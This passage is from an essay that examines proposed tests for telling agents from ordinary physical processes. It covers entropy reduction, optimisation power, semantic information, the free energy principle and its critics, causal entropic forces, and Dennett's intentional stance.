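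The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, replied in Quanta Magazine that the agency she describes involves no conscious desire or intention and can be tested. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that the critique's target is too broad. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, would judge a broad notion of goals by whether it is testable and leads to new discoveries. There is also a more modest case for goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that goal-based explanations can be shorter than algorithmic ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

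The critique offers another answer to the equilibrium problem, which is that natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards food, but nothing selected marbles for rolling downhill. This answer also helps explain how something can fail to reach its goal. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, and we can say that they have missed their goal because the behaviour evolved when shiny horizontal surfaces usually were water. However, this answer makes a system's goals depend on its past. Tugby notes that Nagel and his allies regarded a goal as a fact about how a system is organised now, so a machine that came together by accident could still have one.

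Natural selection also doesn't account for everything people want, such as winning at chess. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people can invent goals with no direct connection to survival or reproduction, and they think we have evidence of these goals because we can ask people about them. This is a difficulty for anyone who attributes goals of their own to drives and memories, because we can only ask about those goals through a person, who may be wrong about them.

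## Do agents lower entropy while ordinary processes raise it?

A gas left to itself spreads out, while a builder gathers scattered timber into a house. These examples suggest a physical test for agency: agents lower entropy, whereas ordinary processes raise it. If the test worked, we could tell minds from gases without first having to identify any goals.

In most versions of the idea, "entropy" means how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose the timber is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 arrangements when the builder arrives. Its entropy is then log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If the builder will build the same house from any of them, only one outcome is possible, so the entropy of the result is zero.

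### Systems that recover

Alex Flint develops this idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and reduces the error (x² − 2)² by repeatedly moving x a short way down the slope:

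$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

The first step takes x from 1 to 1.004, and x eventually settles at about 1.41421. If somebody changes x to 5 while the program is running, it returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Flint overstates the basin by including every number the computer can store. If we change x to −1, the program settles at −1.41421, and if we change it to 100, each step overshoots by more than the last.

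A team of builders shut in with their materials is also an optimising system, because they rebuild any wall you take down. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Billiard balls rolling around a table are not one either, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

The definition doesn't mention an optimiser, because Flint thinks that many optimising systems can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase can be divided this way, but a tree can't. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, and may even regrow from a stump, yet no one part controls its growth. Its DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because every cell has a copy and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint also discusses a puzzle from the researcher Daniel Filan: a person can't earn money without a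 liver, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimising the person's bank balance. Flint compares asking which part does the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Flint's definition isn't meant to separate agents from other systems. A ball in a valley meets it, though only weakly, because a barrier across the slope would stop the ball. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also give the robot a different target, while no tiny change would make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that this difference may be a sign of something like an agent. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thinks the account is missing learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

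### How small was the target?

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to put a number on the squeeze. We rank all the possible states by preference, count those at least as good as the actual outcome, and calculate

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible states}}{\text{number at least as good as the outcome}}$$

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states and the outcome is the eighth best. Eight states are at least that good, and 1,024/8 = 128 = 2⁷, so the outcome scores 7 bits. The best state would score 10 bits, and the 512th best would score 1.

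If a process always ends in one of the best 8 states, with equal chances of each, its entropy falls by 7 bits, from 10 to 3. A process that always ends in one of the worst 8 states, again with equal chances, lowers entropy by just as much, but its outcomes score at most 0.01 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The measure therefore depends on a preference ordering as well as on how predictable the outcome is.

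A high score doesn't prove that anything was optimising. A random draw will land in the best 8 of 1,024 states once in 128 tries on average. As a reader of the essay points out, a fairly good outcome can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits suggests that there isn't one. The score also doesn't measure how many attempts the process needed.

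The measure does not exclude the marble either. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and rank lower ones as better, a marble that stops in the lowest patch scores 10 bits.

### Where the entropy goes

Builders don't break the second law of thermodynamics. The laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states of an isolated system never become the same state, and 1,024 possible worlds can't turn into one. If the timber always ends up as the same house, the differences between its starting arrangements must survive elsewhere, such as in the motion of air molecules.

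Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who forces a switch to 1 when it could have been at 0 or 1. The switch loses one bit of entropy, so its surroundings must gain at least one, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The person cares about the switch but not the photon. Yudkowsky thinks optimisation is possible because agents can move entropy out of the things they care about and into things they don't.

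The minimum heat released by lowering a system's entropy is tiny. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the general rule that lowering a system's entropy by n bits at temperature T releases at least n × kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the same as for Ortega and Braun's molecule in a box, whereas a resting person gives off roughly 100 joules every second.

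*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), by Daniel C, describes three ways to lower the entropy of one part of the world without lowering the total.

The first is to release heat into the environment, as the switch does. The marble does this too, because friction turns its energy of motion into heat as it settles.

The second is to store the entropy in the agent's own memory. Maxwell's demon, the standard example, is an imaginary being that controls a small door between the two halves of a container of gas. It opens the door for molecules moving left and shuts it against those moving right. With the toy gas of 100 molecules, all of them end up on the left, and the gas loses 100 bits of entropy. From the gas alone, nobody could tell which molecules had started on the left and which had come through the door. Since physics is reversible, a record of this must exist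 somewhere, so the demon's memory has to store at least 100 bits. When the memory is full, the demon must erase something before it can continue, and erasing releases heat.

The third way is to use information that the agent already has. Mutual information, written I(A;S), is the amount by which knowing the state of an agent A reduces uncertainty about a system S. The entropy of the two together is

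$$H(A,S) = H(A) + H(S) - I(A;S)$$

Suppose the agent has a note of the switch's position, and an outside observer knows neither the note nor the position. The note and the switch have one bit of entropy each, but they always match, so together they have 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The agent now flips the switch if the note reads 0 and leaves it alone if the note reads 1. The switch always ends up at 1, so its entropy is zero, while the note still has one bit. The total is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the same as before. The agent has lowered the switch's entropy without raising the entropy of anything else, but it can't do this again with the same note, because the note no longer carries information about the switch.

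Since marbles use only the first method, we might look for agency in the use of information. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a relevant limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy that a controller C can remove from a system X if it observes the system before acting. The right side is the sum of the most entropy that any controller could remove without observing the system and the information that C gathers. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that one bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. If the best blind controller could remove 4 bits and another controller removes 7, the second must have gathered at least 3 bits of information.

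A bowl is a blind controller, because it keeps the same shape wherever the marble starts. So we could ask whether a system's entropy fell by more than blind control could have achieved, rather than just whether it fell. The answer depends on which blind controllers we allow. For example, someone who can force the switch to 1 and release the heat can lower the switch's entropy without knowing where it was.

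### Who draws the boundary?

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, links goals to entropy more closely than Flint or Yudkowsky does. Goal-directed behaviour brings many starting states to the same end, so it lowers entropy. Samengo also argues that whenever a system's entropy falls, we can ascribe to it the goal of reaching the states it ends up in.

Whether entropy falls depends on what we count as the system. Somebody who knew the exact state of every particle in the universe would have no uncertainty about it, so for them its entropy would always be zero. Entropy can fall only if we leave something out. When Maxwell's demon sorts a gas, the entropy of the gas falls, and Samengo is willing to say that the gas "wants" to shrink. If we include the demon and its memory, the entropy stays constant and there no longer appears to be a goal. In the same way,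 we count a plant's spring growth as part of the plant but not the debris it leaves on the ground in autumn.

Samengo concludes that agents exist only as constructions that observers make by choosing where to draw boundaries. Some boundaries are still better than others because they allow better predictions. For example, an observer who assumed that the gas wants to shrink would make wrong predictions whenever the demon stopped working.

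This argument shows that a claim about falling entropy must specify a system, but not that we can choose whether that system's entropy falls. Drawing a boundary around the left half of an evenly spread gas doesn't make the entropy of that half fall. Many ordinary facts depend on boundaries in this way, such as the population of a city.

Daniel C objects to a different kind of dependence on observers, in which entropy changes with what they believe. How much more gas the demon can sort depends on how much free memory it has, and that doesn't change when somebody else changes their mind about what the memory contains. Daniel C therefore prefers algorithmic entropy, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the system's state. A memory containing a million zeros has low algorithmic entropy, so the demon could compress it to free up space,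 which it couldn't do with a million random digits. On this definition, a single state has an entropy whatever anyone believes about it, although the exact value varies somewhat with the choice of computer. We still have to decide whether the demon's memory is part of the system.

Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that agency always comes from leaving physical links out of a description. A gas warms up when something compresses it, whether a person pushing a piston or the wind driving air down a mountainside. To a physicist interested only in the gas, both the person and the wind are agents, because the physicist ignores whatever caused them to push.

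Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by what we leave out of our description and why. A meteorite that strikes the Moon is an "external agent" if we aren't interested in where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an "internal agent" because we could reconstruct how it works. A person deciding whether to open the door is an "independent agent" because their workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

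This is a plausible account of why physicists find it useful to talk about agents. But if it also defined what agents are, then a person would, oddly, stop being an independent agent once scientists worked out exactly how their brain produced each decision, even though nothing about the person had changed.

Rovelli also reverses the usual connection between agency and entropy. Choosing one of N options creates log₂ N bits of information, and because choosing is irreversible, it must raise total entropy. In Rovelli's model, a hot body occasionally touches a colder one that has N parts. Each contact warms one part, which stays warmer than the rest until the heat spreads. With 8 parts, each contact creates 3 bits of information by selecting one of them, while the flow of heat from hot to cold raises total entropy.

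According to Rovelli, these ingredients are enough to model an agent. They show how a physical system can select an option and the entropy increase this requires. But an agent with a utility function selects an option because it ranks that option highest, and the hot body has no such ranking of the parts it could warm.

### Freezing water and scrambled eggs

Freezing water shows that a system can lower its own entropy without being an agent. When 18 grams of water, a little over a tablespoon, freezes at 0 °C, it releases about 6,010 joules of heat. Its entropy falls by 6,010/273, or about 22.0 joules per kelvin. If the heat goes into air at −10 °C, the air's entropy rises by 6,010/263, or about 22.8 joules per kelvin, so total entropy still rises. The water's loss equals about 2 × 10²⁴ bits, far more than the 10 bits the builder removed from the timber.

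The ice also meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, since it freezes again if we melt a corner of it. This isn't a problem for Flint, who doesn't say that every optimising system is an agent. It is more of a problem for Samengo, because on Samengo's view we could ascribe to the water the goal of becoming ice. Samengo answers that observers don't bother to ascribe a purpose when they can easily see where the order comes from, as they can with a freezer. That may be true, but then whether we see a goal depends on how easily we can explain the behaviour rather than on the fall in entropy.

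Agents also sometimes raise entropy on purpose. Someone who scrambles an egg mixes the yolk with the white, and there are far more mixed arrangements of the molecules than separate ones. The stove and the cook's body raise entropy further. A defender of the test can't rely on a compensating fall elsewhere, because there needn't be one.

Yudkowsky's measure does better here because it ranks outcomes by preference. Suppose 1,024 equally likely things could happen to the egg, and the cook likes only 8 of them, all kinds of scrambled egg. Any of those 8 scores at least 7 bits, even though scrambling raises the egg's physical entropy. But calculating the score requires knowing what the cook wants, and the entropy test was meant to identify agents without that knowledge.

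We also have to decide what to compare the outcome with. A card dealer who shuffles a new pack takes it from one known order to any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, which raises its entropy from 0 to about 226 bits. Nearly all of these orders suit the dealer equally well, so the result scores almost nothing when compared with a randomly chosen order. But it is extremely improbable when compared with what would have happened if nobody had touched the pack, because the cards would have stayed in their original order. *Measuring Optimization Power* calls for a comparison with what would happen without optimisation, which favours the second option. To make that comparison, however, we must already know what was optimising, so that we can leave it out.

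### What would a system lose without its information?

Living things keep their own entropy low, but so do hurricanes and the convection currents in a heated pan, so this alone can't distinguish agents from ordinary processes.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert turn the role of information into a measurement. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. To measure it, they imagine scrambling the connection between the system and its surroundings and comparing how well the system lasts with and without the scrambling. They usually take low entropy as the sign that it has lasted, so the value of the information is

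$$\Delta V = S_{\text{scrambled}} - S_{\text{actual}}$$

where each S is the entropy of the system's state after a chosen length of time.

One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If we put each bird in a randomly chosen environment, its memories no longer match the hiding places and it is more likely to die within a year, so the information is valuable to the birds. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled into dust after a year than if we had left them alone. The value of their information is therefore close to zero, because rocks keep their entropy low without needing information about their surroundings. The value is also close to zero for hurricanes over an hour, provided that their new surroundings still have warm sea below and cool air above.

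Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it, and it can eat as soon as it is within one location of the food. It begins with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. But if the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. The agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and these have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The information that matters is therefore

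$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

Scrambling the rest does not affect the agent's survival. Scrambling all of it raises the agent's entropy by about 22.1 bits after five time steps, because the agent often heads the wrong way and starves.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This excludes the marble, which would last just as long in another bowl. It also seems to exclude the thermostat. If a thermostat received readings from another house, it would heat its own house badly, but it would last just as long.

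The measure still depends on an observer to decide where the system ends, how long to wait and which starting conditions to consider. Over an hour, for example, the birds would score close to zero too, because few would starve so quickly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the choices that give the highest scores, which might allow researchers to detect agents automatically, but they leave this for future work. They also admit that low entropy is an imperfect sign of survival, since a bird that died and froze solid would keep its entropy low.

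Later researchers have used more direct measures of survival. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the framework to simulated foragers. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers added noise to such foragers' food sensors and measured their expected lifetimes. A little noise made no difference, but beyond a threshold, more noise shortened their lives. Researchers have found similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model planet whose living things help regulate its climate. So having such a threshold isn't enough to make something an agent, unless we also count these oscillator networks and Daisyworld as agents.

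The measure also has less to do with utility than it may seem to. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that survival is a minimal part of almost any utility function, because an agent nearly always has to keep existing to get whatever else it wants. But an agent's other goals can conflict with survival. A male *Antechinus* that can find females will mate and soon die, so its information about where they are shortens its life. The measure gives this information a negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Yet the male gets what it wants, while the bacterium acts against its own goals, if it has any.

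The test is easier to apply to whole animals than to parts of a mind. To apply it to one of the memories Levin discusses, we would have to scramble the connection between the memory and the person's circumstances, then see whether the memory faded sooner. If it lasted just as long, it would score no higher on the test than a rock.

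## Could agents themselves be a kind of thermodynamic process?

The likeness between agents and gases need not be a problem for modelling minds as agents. A person consists of molecules, so everything a person does is a physical process. Some researchers therefore accept the comparison and argue that agents are a special kind of thermodynamic process. The best-known account of what makes them special is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed as a theory of the brain and then extended to anything that lasts.

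In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that things exist and ask what they must therefore do. Biologists often ask instead what things must do in order to exist.

### A boundary made of probabilities

To answer this, they first define a thing by dividing the world's variables into four groups. Internal states are inside the thing, and external states are everything outside it. The other two groups lie between these: sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly affect, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly affect. In a single cell, the sensory states might be those of the membrane, and the active states those of the protein filaments underneath.

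The inside and the outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states, which together form a Markov blanket. The blanket is a statistical boundary, meaning that if you know its states, you can't learn anything more about the inside by looking outside. For example, if someone is in a sealed room with only a telephone, the calls they receive are the sensory states and the calls they make are the active states. If you had a recording of every call, you couldn't use news from outside to better guess what they are doing.

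The next step is to match states inside a thing with states outside it. For a stone lying in a field, a particular history of surface temperatures makes one history of core temperatures most likely, and makes some kinds of weather more likely than others. As long as different surface histories produce different core histories, each core history goes with a probability distribution over the weather. Someone who cut the stone open at midnight and found a warm core could infer that the day had been sunny. Friston and his co-authors say that the inner states encode a belief about the outside, where "belief" just means such a distribution.

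### Two kinds of free energy

Variational free energy measures how badly a belief and an observation fit a model of the world. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write it as

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

Here o is an observation, s is its hidden cause, p gives the model's probabilities, and q is the current belief about the cause. The first term is the surprisal, which is high when the observation is improbable under the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current belief and the one given by Bayes' rule. This divergence is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

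Suppose a lizard's model gives it a 90% chance of being in the sun and a 10% chance of being in the shade. Its skin is warm 90% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade, so overall it has an 83% chance of being warm and a 17% chance of being cold. If the skin turns cold while the lizard is still 90% confident that it is in the sun, F is 1.77 + 0.32, or 2.09. Updating the belief lowers that confidence to 53% and F to 1.77. To lower F further, the lizard has to act. If it moves to a place where its skin is warm and updates its belief again, F falls to 0.19. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference.

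The lizard moves because its model makes cold skin improbable, so the same number serves as a prediction and as a preference.

Thermodynamic free energy is a property of the lizard's own molecules and is measured in joules, while variational free energy is a pure number. Variational free energy also equals an average "energy" minus an entropy, but the energy is −ln p(o, s) and the entropy is that of the lizard's belief about the outside world. Friston and colleagues say that the two are different kinds of quantity, and that lowering variational free energy usually lowers the entropy of the internal states. Physicists also know which large-scale quantities to measure in a gas, such as temperature and volume, but Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle doesn't identify any such variables for the brain.

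### Does the principle make a stone an agent?

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues use "particle" for anything with a Markov blanket, including a person. An inert particle has no active states, so nobody outside could ever observe whether its inner states were inferring anything. They give the interior of a black hole as an example. They say the free energy principle doesn't imply panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because they make claims about inference only for active particles.

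Even a seemingly inert stone may count as active under their definitions. The outermost millimetre can supply the sensory states, the next centimetre the active states and the core the internal states. Heat passes only between neighbouring parts, so the weather doesn't directly affect the active states and the core doesn't directly affect the sensory states, as the definitions require.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the assumptions in one version of the theory force the four groups of states into a chain like this. They doubted that the middle links should then be called "sensory" and "active". Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that such chains may be very common where influences are short-range, and gave a simple cell as an example. A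 stone seems to be another example.

We can also swap the labels and read the field as inferring the state of the stone. Friston and colleagues point out this symmetry themselves, but in the later paper they argue that it doesn't hold for large things in noisy surroundings.

So we can describe a stone as performing inference, at least in this thin sense. Friston and his co-authors call the free energy principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. A researcher has to add a specific model before the free energy principle predicts anything, and only that model can turn out to be false.

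### Gaps in the argument

Biehl and colleagues checked the mathematics of Friston's 2013 version. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature, one about which variables influence which and one about which are statistically independent in the long run, and proved that neither implies the other. They also found a counterexample to the theory's central lemma. Another step assumed that if the gap between a system's belief and the correct belief has zero slope, there is no gap. That doesn't follow, because a quantity can have zero slope without being zero. They added that these problems don't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy, and that the general idea might still be worth pursuing.

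In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted some of these points but denied that any was fatal. They said that the principle covers only blankets that arise because many variables don't directly influence one another, a condition they hadn't stated in early versions. In later versions, they define the belief that the inner states encode as the correct one, which closes the gap. But if a stone's core encodes the correct belief by definition, the fact that it does so doesn't show that the stone is good at inference.

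In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley studied simple linear systems with random noise and found that the conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. The systems that qualified lacked the asymmetry between perception and action that living things usually have. They also argued that a central step in the argument for the principle wrongly equates the movement of the average state with the average movement of states. The two usually differ, because a system's state depends on its past as well as its present surroundings.

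A related objection, from Raja and colleagues, is that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds that as systems gain variables, the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1, provided we allow "soft" blankets that leak a little. This reply preserves the principle's scope, but it makes blankets less useful for identifying agents, because nearly every large system would have one.

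*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, examines how a technical idea from statistics came to be used to settle disputes about the mind. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, says it distinguishes the original Markov blankets, which were tools for reasoning about a model, from those in Friston's theory, which are apparently real boundaries between agents and their environments.

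Suppose a statistician builds a model in which rain makes a path wet, and wet paths and smooth shoes both make people slip. In this model, the Markov blanket of "wet path" consists of rain, slipping and shoes, because once the statistician knows those three, knowing the season doesn't help them predict whether the path is wet. The shoes are part of this Markov blanket, but they aren't part of the path's physical boundary.

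*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defends Friston by placing the two uses on a continuum. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Beni and Friston themselves warn against treating features of such models as literal features of the systems they describe. If they are right, we can't discover which parts of a mind are agents just by looking for blankets, because the blankets we find depend on the variables we chose to model.

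### Systems that infer their own actions

Friston answers the problem of the stone by saying that only some kinds of particle behave like agents. Particles large enough for random fluctuations to average out are "conservative", and Friston and colleagues compare their behaviour to a thermostat's. A "strange" particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly affect its internal states. It registers its actions only through their effects on its senses, so it has beliefs about its own actions as well as the outside world. An observer sees a fish hunting for food, but on this account the simplest such fish believes that the water is carrying it towards food.

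Strange particles look as if they choose actions by their expected free energy, which has two parts:

$$\text{expected free energy} = \text{expected cost} - \text{expected information gain}$$

The cost of an outcome is its surprisal. In one simulation, a strange particle had to work out whether it was looking at an upright, an inverted or a rotated face. It had no preferences, so it chose where to look based only on how much it expected to learn. It made eight eye movements, and it expected to learn less from places it had just looked at.

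Beni and Friston contrast a cooling cup of tea with the person who drinks it. The cup loses heat until it reaches room temperature, and we can describe this as minimising free energy without supposing that the cup has any expectations about its actions. The drinker adds cold milk because she predicts what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. She may also take a careful sip, risking a burnt tongue to find out how hot the tea is. Beni and Friston distinguish the two by this ability to model the future consequences of alternative actions, which they call temporal depth. They attribute it to people and many animals, but not to tea, the weather or evolution.

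The stone is not a strange particle. Heat flows both ways, so if its outermost layer warmed the core directly, the core would also warm that layer, which the definition of a sensory state rules out. The core therefore has to exchange heat with the active layer, which a strange particle's internal states can't do. A thermostat is harder to exclude, because the metal strip that bends as a room warms up is directly affected only by the air, not by the heater. It therefore has the same causal structure as a strange particle, although it doesn't compare alternative actions.

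So we need temporal depth as well as the right wiring to separate the tea drinker from the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who don't rely on the free energy principle, also require agents to anticipate possible futures.

### Expecting and wanting

If the disutility of an outcome is its surprisal, then a system prefers whatever its model makes probable. Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue in *The utilitarian brain* that this notion of preference is inadequate and that attempts to reduce utility to expectation fail on several kinds of task.

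Probabilities alone don't explain which mistakes doctors and scientists try hardest to avoid. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have cancer. One test misses 3 of them and gives 10 false alarms, and another misses 1 and gives 100. The first test makes 13 mistakes and the second makes 101, but doctors might well choose the second. If a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the first test's mistakes do as much harm as 3,010 false alarms, and the second's only as much as 1,100. In research, the priorities are often the other way round. Scientists usually allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, because a false discovery can waste years of other people's work.

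Another kind is deciding what to do for the sake of a goal. People have died for political causes they thought were hopeless, and a student who expects to fail an exam may still study for it. Hemmatian and colleagues also report failures on some multi-armed bandit tasks, in which people repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs.

A defender can reply that "expected" has a special meaning here. To represent a strong dislike of missed cancers, we give them a tiny probability in the part of the model that describes preferred outcomes. This always works for a finite set of outcomes, because the formula for the equilibrium distribution turns any utility function into probabilities. But it means people "expect" things they think won't happen. Hemmatian and colleagues object that such a broad notion of expectation is almost impossible to test.

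They do not object to models that take preferences as a separate input, and they propose one with adjustable weights for information and reward. This seems a sensible way to model choice, but the preferences then come from outside the free energy principle.

### Keeping options open

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer tried to do without preferences altogether. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), they proposed that intelligent behaviour results from a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

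$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

S_c is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state X over the next τ seconds. The force at the present state X₀ points in the direction of the fastest rise in this entropy, and T_c sets its strength.

Suppose a walker in a corridor of five squares steps left or right at random but has to turn back at the ends. Over two steps, the walker has four equally likely paths from the middle square, which gives 2 bits of entropy. The squares on either side of the middle give 1.5 bits, and the end squares give 1 bit. A causal entropic force would therefore push the walker towards the middle, much as a particle in a box moved to the centre in one of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations.

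In one simulation, a pole hung from a cart on a hinge. The force acted only on the cart, but it swung the pole up and kept it balanced upright, even though nobody had programmed balancing as a goal. A balanced pole can easily move to many other positions.

The physicist Bert Kappen found a problem with the definition. If time advances in steps and the random pushes are equally variable everywhere, the entropy of the paths is the same from every starting state, so there is no force. In the corridor, the entropy varies only because the walls restrict the walker. Without walls, every square gives four equally likely paths. Friston and colleagues' introduction to the free energy principle derives a formula that supports Kappen. In it, the entropy of paths over a given length of time depends only on the size of the random fluctuations. The angle of the pole doesn't change how variable the pushes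 on the cart are, so the balancing presumably depends on further choices, such as how finely the program distinguishes paths. Kappen also argued that the description was incomplete for continuous time.

A related quantity, empowerment, measures only the variety that the agent controls. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. If one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, someone who can press either has up to 1 bit of empowerment. If a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on and the buttons have no effect, the future is just as varied, but the person's empowerment is zero.

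Even with this improvement, keeping options open can't be all that agents want. People marry, take vows and sell their houses, knowing that this rules out some futures. The cart also differs from a gas, whose molecules respond to the forces acting on them now, because a computer had to estimate the cart's possible futures and then apply the push.

### Fluctuations and work

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, looks for the difference in what agents consist of. Kiefer asks what an artificial system would need in order to value anything, as opposed to behaving as if it did, and proposes that living agents draw on their own physical fluctuations. Small random movements inside an organism combine into coherent action at larger scales, within limits that its structure sets. In a digital computer, the hardware suppresses fluctuations so that each transistor gives a definite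 0 or 1, and large enough fluctuations would wreck the program. A simulated agent may follow the equations of free energy minimisation, but the physics of the machine doesn't drive its choices in the way those equations describe.

Kiefer treats fire as a pure example of life in the broad sense of self-perpetuating movement. Kiefer admits that such a minimal account of agency seems to rule nothing out, because every physical system fluctuates. To exclude computer programs, Kiefer says they may contain no coherent agent at the scale where we ascribe intelligence to them.

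A program could also use heat fluctuations to guide its choices, if a circuit converted them into random numbers. Kiefer could reply that the fluctuations still pass through a digital code, whereas in an organism the physical process and the thinking are the same thing. It would help to know what this allows an organism to do that the program can't. Without an answer, the distinction describes what living agents are made of but doesn't explain why something made differently couldn't be an agent.

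*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces per nat (about 1.44 bits) of information it irreversibly processes. This measure could apply to a system made of any material. To find what the system contributed, we compare what happened with what would have happened if its boundary had stayed passive.

Fagan's measure gives someone who sets off an avalanche with a small explosive charge credit for all the extra energy released, but gives none to someone who only watches an avalanche that would have happened anyway. A falling rock could have the same effect as the charge, so Fagan adds a step that keeps only the part of the effect that serves a goal. The person applying the measure has to supply that goal, so the measure can show how efficiently a system serves it but not whether the goal is the system's own.

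### A goal that everything shares

The psychologist Rod Swenson holds that physical systems, including organisms, take whichever available paths raise entropy fastest. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, object that if hurricanes and people both have the goal of maximising entropy, having a goal no longer explains what anything does. They borrow the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. Sid would produce entropy whether he climbed the hill or lay down at the bottom, so we need to know something else about him to understand why he climbed. Living things also often slow the release of energy, since an organism would reach equilibrium fastest by dying.

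Froese and colleagues propose that goal-directed behaviour must, at least in principle, be measurably different from behaviour without goals. They suggest that goals show up as extra unpredictability in the body's processes and faster entropy production. This is speculative, but it gives researchers something to measure.

The same objection applies to the basic form of the free energy principle, because minimising variational free energy seems to be about as common as maximising entropy. The most promising answer in this literature is Beni and Friston's appeal to planning, because it gives a reason to treat the tea and its drinker differently. Planning is a sensible way to distinguish agents from other systems, but someone who had never heard of free energy could make the same distinction.

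This standard would also exclude many parts of a mind that people have called agents. A researcher could probably find a Markov blanket around one of Levin's self-preserving memories. But to count as an agent, the memory would also have to model what would happen if it acted differently, and nothing in Levin's account suggests that it does.

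## What tests separate an agent from a mere process?

The tea drinker, unlike the tea, makes plans. We can't observe a plan directly, so we have to infer it from what a system does or how it works inside. Most tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for this start from Dennett's intentional stance.

### Predicting a thing by treating it as rational

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a thermostat, we might calculate how far its metal strip bends at each temperature. In the design stance, we assume the thermostat works as its makers intended, so we expect the heating to come on when the room is colder than the dial setting. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it ought to believe and want, and predict it will do whatever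 best serves those desires.

We can take the intentional stance towards anything, because every system can be trivially described as pursuing a goal. In Dennett's example, we suppose that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that furniture doesn't move unless somebody moves it. The lectern fails Dennett's test because treating it as rational predicts nothing that we couldn't predict just as easily from physics or design.

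A chess player easily passes the test of being easier to predict as an agent than as a physical process. If a strong player's queen is under attack, we can expect the player to move it, defend it or threaten something equally valuable. In principle, a physicist could predict the same thing by tracking every particle in the player's body, but nobody could do the calculations.

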